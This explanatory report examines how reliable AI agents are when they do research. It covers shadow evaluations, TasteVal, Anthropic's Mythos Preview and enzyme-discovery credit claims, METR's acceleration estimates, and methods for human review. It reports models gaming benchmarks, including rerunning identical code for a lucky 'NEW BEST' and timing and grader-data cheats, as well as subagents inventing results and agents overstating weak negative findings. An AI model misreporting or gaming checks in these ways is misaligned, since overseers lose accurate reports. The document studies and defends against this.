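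- Too little backtracking. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never changed direction again, although it had about 110 hours left.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Instruction drift, or losing track of instructions as the work goes on. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit.

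These failures made each other worse. Each agent began with its best and most ambitious idea, tested it quickly and less thoroughly than its later ones, then dropped it on thin evidence and moved on to something safer.

### Small experiments, large conclusions

The TabPFN agent concluded that signals from inside the model don't improve an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" because the agent had tried only a few internal signals. In Nguyen's experience those signals don't work, so the individual results may well be right, but they don't cover signals the agent never tried.

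The data were also weak. The agent used real tables but artificially altered most of them to imitate a change in the population. Its alternative alarm, which used only the model's predictions, scored 0.76 on the artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper compared the alarm with two leading methods only on the artificial changes.

In the Personas project, the agent chose five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. When it expanded the list to ten, the results no longer held. Its main measure of a trait was the share of words from a list for that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the model might only have picked up the vocabulary. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure weak and potentially circular. He also suspected that the small training sets largely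 explained why the agent had failed to produce harmful behaviour, in which case the failure would reflect the data more than the nature of personas.

Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' negative results as underpowered. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. Suppose a method adds one point to a score, chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, and a researcher accepts only gains larger than two standard errors. Three runs with the method and three without give a power of about 22%, so the experiment would miss the real gain about 78 times in 100. Sixteen runs of each would raise the power to about 80%.

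The lower an experiment's power, the less a negative result should change anyone's mind. A researcher who starts out giving the method a 50% chance of working should still give it about 44% if the smaller experiment finds no effect, and about 17% if the larger one finds none. An agent that drops an idea after three runs has learned very little about it, and a paper that reports "no effect" on that basis is misleading even if every number in it is correct. Higher power would not have justified the broad TabPFN conclusion, though, because more runs on the same six signals can't show that the result holds for a seventh.

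Both agents disclosed these weaknesses, but a reader could hardly tell which limitations mattered. Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's honesty "commendable" and thought it sometimes overstated its limitations. Africa found the Personas paper "dense and heavily hedged", and its main text had no charts of the results. The TabPFN paper described its alarm as one kind of statistical test in the main text and as a different method, a simple threshold, in an appendix. Someone looking for the main finding would see a firm negative result and would need to know the field to realise that one of the many caveats undermined it.

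### Claims the agents withdrew

Before the experiments, twelve collaborators predicted what would happen. Of the eleven who answered the question about likely failures, seven expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, and four expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues then read the raw model output and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its paper more convincing.

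The agents gave up their more marketable claims. The Personas agent tested its method against a rival with the same training budget, and changed the paper when the result overturned its headline claim. When the TabPFN agent repeated its work on a second model, its negative finding briefly seemed to be wrong, which would have made the paper more exciting. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. Both projects included code to reproduce every result, although the folders were disorganized.

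This is very different from the hidden reruns in InnovationEval, or from the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, where 114 of 135 papers failed the integrity check. One likely reason is that InnovationEval set a score to beat, which an agent could inflate by repeating runs, and the shadow evaluations did not. Some of the study's coauthors, however, argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking. The objection has some force, since a modest negative paper is presumably easier to defend than an ambitious one, but its readers still get accurate numbers.

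The subagents were less reliable than they appear from the final papers. The five results they invented or misrepresented never reached a final draft, because the orchestrator followed its instruction to double-check their work. This is encouraging because developers can easily add such an instruction. In Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, which lacked that check, the evaluating agent relied on report files instead of the raw logs.

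The orchestrator caught five out of five cases, but this does not establish its detection rate. Kirgis and colleagues found the cases by analysing the logs, so the count leaves out any error that both they and the orchestrator missed. They also did not run the same projects without the instruction, so it is unclear how much difference the instruction made. The orchestrator checked whether its subagents had reported their work correctly. This check does not reveal whether an experiment was too small to support its conclusion, which was the more serious fault in both papers.

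### What the AI reviewers noticed

Each agent could send its drafts to a reviewing subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also use three outside AI review tools. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the experts made later.

| Expert's objection | Objection from the agent's own reviewer |
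|---|---|
| Personas: no principled reason for the choice of traits | The traits are "hand-picked" and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas: the word-list measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN: a few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN: the agent rebuilt a rival method although its code was public | The comparison depends on the agent's own versions of its rivals |

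When a reviewer objected that the evidence did not support a claim, the agents mostly narrowed the claim or added a qualification, and seldom ran a better experiment. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision this way, each ending in a "weak reject". Africa wrote in a progress report that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

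Part of the problem was that the reviews listed fatal objections next to minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to praise. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other reviewers had been far more critical.

These results are weak evidence that AI reviewers can already judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The subagents were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Even people often disagree about the quality of research. Anthropic built a benchmark from experts' preferences between 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with 77% of those preferences. Still, the subagents'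 objections were often good, and a person who had read them during the project could have ordered a stronger experiment while there was still money and time to run it.

### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

AI models now outperform experts at a narrower part of research, choosing experiments when the problem is already fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight machine-learning tasks that they keep secret so that models cannot train on them. In a similar task they published as an example, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages to train a small model, aiming for the lowest possible prediction error.

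The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent writes all the code, runs the experiment, and reports the results without interpreting them. The model then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours on a single GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

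The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Its advantage was mostly speed, since its final improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14% larger than the best expert's.

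### How both results can hold

Opus 5.5 is newer than the model in the shadow evaluations, but that can't fully explain the difference in results, because Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the older model, Opus 4.8. Its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, and its final results were about level with the best expert's. So the same model can roughly match experts on TasteVal and still write papers that experts reject.

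A better explanation is that TasteVal supplies much of what the shadow agents had to work out for themselves. Each task comes with data, a measure and a reliable score for every attempt, so a bad idea soon gets a poor score. The Personas agent had to invent its own measure, a count of cheerful words, and treated a rise in that count as progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by withholding the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scores. Both models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5 mostly took the examples from its training data, so its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

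TasteVal's rules also prevent one of the five failures, stopping early. The shadow agents stopped with much of their budget unused, but a model in TasteVal may not stop until it has used up its allotted compute or time.

TasteVal's tasks do not require much invention either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final solutions by novelty, and none contained a component missing from the literature. This suggests that a researcher can do well on TasteVal by combining and adjusting known methods, whereas the TabPFN question required a new one. The result is not evidence that people are more inventive than agents, because the human experts' solutions contained no new components either.

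For someone reading an agent's report, the most important difference is that TasteVal grades a final solution, not a conclusion. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A model can follow several false leads this way and still finish with a good solution, and the hidden test scores only that solution. In a paper, each false lead could appear as a finding.

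### How far two papers can be trusted

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Africa complained in a side comment that the Personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen, though Africa said this comment did not belong in the review. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the main objections, because reviewing subagents that saw only the finished papers raised many of them too.

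The team's views are another possible source of bias. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will automate AI research, will soon lead to runaway progress. They recruited coauthors who disagreed with them, and the group's estimates of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Those coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first ideas.

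The software around the model may have held it back. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN project and five in the other, each of which erased some of the agent's working memory. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, reports that Cong Lu, who co-created The AI Scientist, thought the set-up had too few guardrails and that stricter ones would easily fix some of the problems. That is plausible for the page limits and the unspent money, but less convincing for the choice of data, because there the agent needed to recognise that its evidence was poor.

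Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with little left to properly test the one it chose. Its experiments were again underpowered, but it found a dataset with real changes to work on, registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

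The design may also have encouraged weak negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had no answer. No human team attempted the questions under the same limits, and the original authors had spent months on them. A good researcher with six days might also have written a poor paper, but probably would not have left more than half the budget unused, as the agents did.

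Newer models would very likely score higher than 1 or 2 out of 6, since the compute multiplier of the leading models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. It is less clear whether they would also interpret results better. Fable 5.1, which is newer than Opus 4.8, chose experiments about 1.7 times as efficiently as the experts but still seldom checked whether a gain was larger than chance.

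## Anthropic: discovery claims re-examined after the fact

The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that the agent had done the research alone. Inside an AI company, people and agents work on the same projects, so a researcher who hears that "the model found it" has to ask how much the model contributed. Anthropic had to answer that question in early 2026, shortly after its staff began using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

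### Early claims about Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff the first version of the model on 24 February. Within weeks, they had made several claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, reports that the contributions were real but "smaller or differently shaped" than people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably executed an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the credit became less clear once Anthropic considered the full timeline.

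In an invented example, a researcher writes in meeting notes that a model's early layers might need smaller training updates. A week later, a colleague who missed the meeting asks Mythos Preview to speed up training. Mythos Preview reads the notes, runs forty experiments and reports a 3% gain from smaller updates. The colleague tells everyone that Mythos Preview had a clever idea. Someone who had read the notes would know that the idea came from the researcher, and would credit Mythos Preview only with running the experiments well.

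Anthropic describes the outcome of its follow-up but not the method. It doesn't say how many claims there were, and it is unclear whether the people who re-examined them read the logs or only talked to the researchers involved. Anthropic separately interviewed researchers about whether earlier models had helped with the advances behind Mythos Preview. The researchers confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from AI. They were presumably in the best position to know, but they were also judging how much of the credit was theirs.

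Anthropic acknowledges that its focus on positive claims introduces some selection bias. Suppose a model does half of the important work in each of twenty projects. Staff first estimate its share at 80% in five projects, 20% in another five, and 50% in the other ten. If Anthropic re-examines only the five projects with 80% estimates, it will lower all five. It might then conclude that staff overrate the model, although their first estimates averaged 50%. To find errors in both directions, Anthropic would have to re-examine a random sample of projects, including some in which nobody had credited the model with anything.

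Anthropic also followed up quickly, publishing the card six weeks after the model's first internal release. It notes that it becomes more confident about the size of a contribution over time, so some of these verdicts may have changed.

### Faults in ordinary research work

The card includes three examples of poor work by the model. Claude searched internal reports of problems and summarised what it found, and people checked the examples. The examples illustrate faults that Anthropic considers typical, but they can't show how often those faults occur.

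In the first case, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimisations to another kind of processor. The user caught four factual errors and kept finding more after asking twice for fact-checking. The user then asked for a "triple-check", which turned up four more bugs, including a function the model had invented. Later in the session, the model reported that a training run had finished after processing 100% of its target tokens. When the user doubted this, the model discovered that it had read the target instead of the progress so far, a simple case of misattribution. A person who knew the project could also notice, without opening a file, that the training error was too high for a finished run.

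The second example began with a question about whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory answers, supporting the second with outdated documentation recalled from memory. The user then asked it to run a test, and a single API request answered the question.

The third closely resembles the reruns in InnovationEval. After optimising a program's speed, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds in its notes, yet labelled an outlier of 7.473 "NEW BEST". This apparent gain of 1.4% was very probably luck, since the outlier was about two standard deviations from the median and there were so many reruns. The model had written "same code, lucky measurement", so anyone who read the notes could see what had happened,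 but a results table with only the best time would have hidden it.

Anthropic's formal tests had better protection against this. The model found two new ways to cheat in them. It moved the work it was supposed to speed up outside the timed part of the program, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Software scanned every transcript for problems, Anthropic excluded the affected attempts, and people checked all the top scores by hand. Checking the top scores is a sensible use of limited time, since cheating and luck both raise scores.

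Outside testers found more serious weaknesses. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem, work the testers estimated would take an experienced research engineer between several days and a week. But it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. In June, METR (2026) saw something similar with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

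### An enzyme system and an earlier, unpublished finding

On 23 September, Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. Its agents had searched the DNA of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. A series of repeated DNA sequences lay next to the genes for one family of these enzymes. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named the new system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

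About 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Constantin reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that an agent spotted the repeats "by eye".

In early October, nobody knew what the system did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the accompanying technical report. Its six authors, all Anthropic employees, had not shown that the enzyme is active and described its function for the phage as "currently unknown". Feng Zhang of MIT, who reviewed the report for Anthropic, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". The evidence supports the comparison with CRISPR only in how the DNA is arranged.

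Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. He first found them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and the team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". The team had not published its findings, but Mestre said it had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had also used Claude regularly to write code and draft manuscripts. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, Mestre says the team may have given the model important findings by doing so.

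Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If so, researchers in the field may already have known about the repeats, even if no one had published work on them.

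Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Anthropic's scientists with "only high-level direction" and says they were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes two phases. In the first, agents searched without human intervention and delivered written reports to human reviewers. In the second, the authors "directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code.

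The announcement may be accurate about the moment of discovery, but it omits that people directed the analysis that followed, and so gives the model more credit than the longer version does.

| Part of the work | Who did it, on Anthropic's account | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the underlying enzyme | Earlier researchers | Little, since Anthropic concedes this |
| Choosing where to search | Anthropic's scientists, through the prompt | How much the prompt suggested |
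| Noticing the repeats | A Claude agent | Whether Mestre's findings reached it in some way |
| Analysing the candidate | Scientists directed, Claude wrote and ran code | Who proposed each step |
| Laboratory experiments | Scientists | Little |
| Explaining the function | Nobody yet | Almost everything |

### Records that would settle the credit

No single record can settle every question in the dispute. To establish who noticed the repeats first, Mestre's team would need dated files such as drafts, analysis code or its own conversations with Claude. Even if these showed that the team had the finding before September, they couldn't show that Anthropic's agents had learned it from the team.

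Investigating that possibility requires access to Anthropic's training data. An outside examiner could search it for the word "jumbotrons", for distinctive sentences from the team's drafts, and for the repeats. If the search found nothing, Anthropic's denial would be much stronger. If it found a match, the examiner would still have to trace the source, because other researchers might have described the same system in public.

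Anthropic could also run a cheaper test by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre's team first gave Claude its findings. If the older model also flagged the repeats, that would show that an agent can find them without the team's help, but not that the newer model did. A failure would be less informative, because the older model might just be worse at biology. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty when newer models had memorised the method it was asking them to invent.

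The logs of all 949 agent sessions would help establish how much people guided the search, but only together with records of what happened before and after those sessions. A prompt to "look for unusual enzymes" leaves nearly everything to the agents, while a prompt to "look for reverse transcriptases next to repeated DNA" already includes half of the discovery. An examiner would need the exact prompt, its earlier drafts, and any failed searches that led the scientists to revise it. The examiner would also need the reviewers' notes, because picking one promising report out of many is a scientific contribution even if the agents wrote them all.

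The same gap affects the claims about Mythos Preview. An agent's log starts when someone gives the agent a task, but the idea may have come from a conversation a month earlier. Agents probably also record their own work better than people do, which can make their share look larger later. A team can correct for this by writing down what its members already suspect and what they have tried before it starts an agent. Even brief notes could prevent long arguments and help a reviewer judge whether the agent tested an idea or only confirmed what its instructions implied.

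A team could also measure the human contribution by giving twenty fresh agents the same data with a much vaguer prompt. If eighteen of them reported the repeats, the original wording hardly mattered, but if none did, the people who wrote the prompt deserve much of the credit. A full search takes 21 hours and roughly 216 million tokens, so this would be expensive, but a small part of the DNA database would be enough for a first trial.

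### How much faster research has become

Single discoveries matter less to Anthropic's risk policy than the overall pace of research. Under the version in force in April, one sign of danger was AI doubling the speed of AI progress. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking this had not happened. One was that the discoveries claimed for Mythos Preview looked smaller when re-examined. Another came from a survey in which technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double the speed of overall progress, because new ideas also need computing power for large-scale tests. Doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

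Those figures imply a fairly weak link between productivity and progress. If the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and doubling that rate takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the power is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then multiplies the rate of progress by only 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

Staff surveys are poor evidence for such a calculation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's survey of model use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to this kind of survey. The April card describes another survey, which had only 18 respondents. One of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level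 researcher or engineer, and Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would have changed that person's answer.

By August, Anthropic's error was in the other direction. Its public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, twelve months of research would produce what had previously taken about 23.6 months.

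METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is reasonable because the public sentence, though consistent with the central estimate, as the InnovationEval write-ups were with their best runs, left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

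METR's fuller investigation took more than eleven weeks, from August to October, and as much staff time as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR compared the recent rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

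| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The overall judgment applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers a program can grade. It is therefore a better guide to the models' scores than to whether the research behind them is sound.

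METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If that is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's April figures imply that this would take a productivity gain of about 22 times. Staff may have become that much more productive in six months, but it seems at least as likely that the April calculation underestimated how much AI could speed up progress. METR's estimates are also uncertain enough to explain some of the discrepancy.

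Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

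Even full publication might not have ended the disagreement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But it would have let other experts argue for their own interpretations, as the chemists did with the A-Lab's X-ray scans.

The November assessment was still more independent than METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) explains that the September evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text for the system card.

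News reports shortened the November findings further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The sentence leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3, much as the phone message in the learning-rate example left out the individual scores.

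On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders can check the rate of progress at least roughly by applying Anthropic's benchmark method to public scores, but they cannot check its expectations this way.

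## How human review of AI-run experiments can be organised

METR spent more than eleven weeks checking how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Few people who receive an agent's report can spend even a day on it, and some of the evidence they need may be missing because nobody told the agent to keep it. Review takes much less work if a team prepares for it before the first run.

### Before the runs

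A written plan fixes what will count as success before anyone sees a score. In the invented learning-rate experiment, the agent should also have specified in its plan that average accuracy was the main measure, and included a rule for runs that crash or use a wrong setting, such as repeating them with the same seed.

The plan should also settle routine choices. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes many failed reproductions of published results to details that the papers omit, such as how researchers treated missing values or which cases they excluded. An agent that makes these choices after seeing the scores can pick whichever version looks best.

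A stopping rule determines when the agent stops adding runs. Suppose a new method has no effect, and the agent uses a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the agent tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. A rule such as "six seeds per schedule, then stop" removes the extra chances of a false alarm. The rule should also set a minimum number of runs, since the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their most ambitious ideas after very little testing.

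A plan is a useful check only if the agent can't rewrite it afterwards without being noticed. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study that used Claude and GPT agents as research assistants, the researchers registered every experiment in advance. Before they opened the seeds, they also computed a hash of each registration, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They tested each analysis script on positive controls, which contain an effect the script should find, and negative controls, which contain none, before running it on the results.

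The study's checks caught two errors. A statistic about a game had wrongly included decisions players made when they had no ammunition, and an agent had shortened the manuscript while drafting it without reporting the change.

A fixed plan can make it harder to pursue unexpected results, which are often the interesting part of research. The agent can still pursue one if it adds a dated amendment to the plan and labels the result exploratory. Someone then has to confirm the result with runs other than the ones that suggested it.

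### During the runs

While the agent works, the team needs to keep a register of every run somewhere the agent cannot edit it. The software that allocates processors can add a row when a run starts, with the code version, settings and seed, then fill in the outcome when the run ends. Because the row is added before the score is known, the agent can't leave a run out of the register because it went badly. In the learning-rate example, the register would have twelve rows, and a reader could compare them with the nine in the agent's table.

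Runs that bypass the scheduler do not appear in the register. An agent with access to a spare graphics processor (GPU) could train models on it without any record, so the scheduler has to be the only way to get computing time. Comparing the GPU-hours in the register with the hardware's own usage figures is a quick way to check for unrecorded runs.

A person also needs to approve some steps, but only a few, because someone who gets a request every five minutes will soon approve them all without reading. The best candidates are steps that change the question or are hard to undo:

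- replacing the main measure, the dataset or the method
- abandoning the main hypothesis
- spending a large part of the budget
- opening the held-out test

An agent may not recognise that it has changed the method. In Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, for example, Claude Code swapped one algorithm for another and kept the old name. Software can therefore trigger some requests for human review automatically, such as whenever the scoring program or a data file changes.

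### EviBound's two gates

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built checks of this kind into the software around a group of agents. Without the checks, the agents claimed success on all eight test tasks, and a program could verify none of the claims. With them, each task goes through five steps:

1. The agents write a contract that names the run, the files it must leave behind, and the measures it must log with their permitted ranges, such as a validation loss between 0 and 5.
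2. At the approval gate, the system rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7.
3. The code runs in an isolated environment and logs its results to MLflow, a widely used program for tracking experiments.
4. At the verification gate, a program asks MLflow whether the run exists, whether it finished and whether all the promised files are there. If the contract requires particular measures, the program also checks that they are within range.
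5. Claims that pass go into the report. The system sends the others back for repair, with at most two retries at each stage.

| Arrangement | Result on eight tasks | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 8 claimed, 0 verified | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 2 failed verification | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 7 verified, 1 blocked before it ran | 26 minutes |

The zero in the top row means that the evidence was missing. Logging to MLflow was optional in that arrangement, so the agents may have completed some tasks without recording them. For the middle row, Chen's tables are inconsistent about whether five or six tasks passed.

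The verification gate stopped both bad claims in the middle row before they reached a report. In one task, the agent had committed to eight measures but logged five. In the other, it gave a placeholder instead of a run number and did not save its files. The approval gate caught such faults before the agents spent time on the run. This is useful, but it is a smaller contribution than the paper implies when it states that only two gates eliminate false claims.

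The repair step is the weakest part of the design. When the approval gate detected that the training code did not compute three of the eight measures, the system removed those three from the contract. The system also sends a contract back for revision when a measure is out of range, which lets agents relax the criterion after seeing the result. A plan is supposed to prevent this, so a person should approve any such change.

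The gate also doesn't compare the report's sentences with the files. Chen gives the example of a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the file contains 76.2%. If the contract allows anything from 0 to 100%, the run passes, and a claim checker or a person has to catch the mismatch.

Chen tried each arrangement once, on tasks of two to eight minutes, with the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a run either exists or it doesn't. This holds for the check, but an agent may save its files on one attempt and not on the next. The experiment is good evidence that a program using few resources can block claims that have no files behind them, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the remaining claims are correct.

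### At the hand-off

The reviewer should receive a table that links each claim to its runs, with the failures and departures from the plan beside it. For the learning-rate experiment it could look like this:

| Claim | Runs behind it | Failures and departures |
|---|---|---|
| Old schedule averages 61.0 | Old schedule, seeds 1–4 | Seeds 5 and 6 crashed |
| New schedule averages 63.0 | New schedule, seeds 1–3 | Seed 4 crashed; seeds 5 and 6 excluded because they trained twice as long |
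| New schedule is better | All seven valid runs | Plan required twelve; the whole gain comes from seed 3 |

A reader who saw the last row would not switch schedules on this evidence. Software should fill in as much of the third column as possible by comparing the register with the plan, because agents' reports tend to resemble the plan even when the work departed from it. An agent can add the reasons for any departures.

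Ding and colleagues propose a similar checklist for published work. For each disclosure, it gives the fault that the disclosure would reveal and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept.

### After the hand-off

Recomputation comes next because it takes little time and computing. A person or program recalculates the main numbers from the raw result files, which exposes arithmetic mistakes and numbers from the wrong run. Rerunning the experiment with new seeds takes more of both, but it is the only way to find out whether a correctly reported score was due to luck.

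Recomputing an analysis and repeating an experiment can both give matching results even when the conclusion is wrong. This would probably have happened if someone had recomputed the A-Lab's fits and heated the same powders again, so the chemists had to look at the X-ray scans themselves. Similarly, a reviewer of the arithmetic experiment would need to read twenty or thirty of the model's answers. The new schedule may have taught the model to write answers in a form that the grading program accepts more often, raising its measured accuracy without improving its arithmetic.

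### How many claims to check

A reviewer who can't check every claim can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of a report's claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten claims at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 checks.

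| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance that ten checks find an error | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 11 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 230 |

These figures assume a long report. The chance is higher in a short one because each sound claim the reviewer rules out raises the share of wrong claims among those left. If four of a report's 40 claims are wrong, ten checks have a 70% chance of finding at least one of them.

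When reviewers check a sample of an AI's output, the number of checks matters far more than the percentage checked. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises verifying every reference that a chatbot writes from memory, but only a 25% sample of the facts that a tool extracts from a supplied paper, because such tools make fewer mistakes. Checking less where errors are less likely is sensible, but 25% of eight facts is only two checks. If each fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, two checks would find an error only 19% of the time, while 50 checks (25% of 200 facts) would almost certainly find one.

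The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim. If the reviewer notices only one in three, ten checks have a 29% chance of finding an error, and it takes 68 checks to raise that chance to 90%. Tracing ten claims to their runs is therefore usually better than reading fifty and judging whether they sound right.

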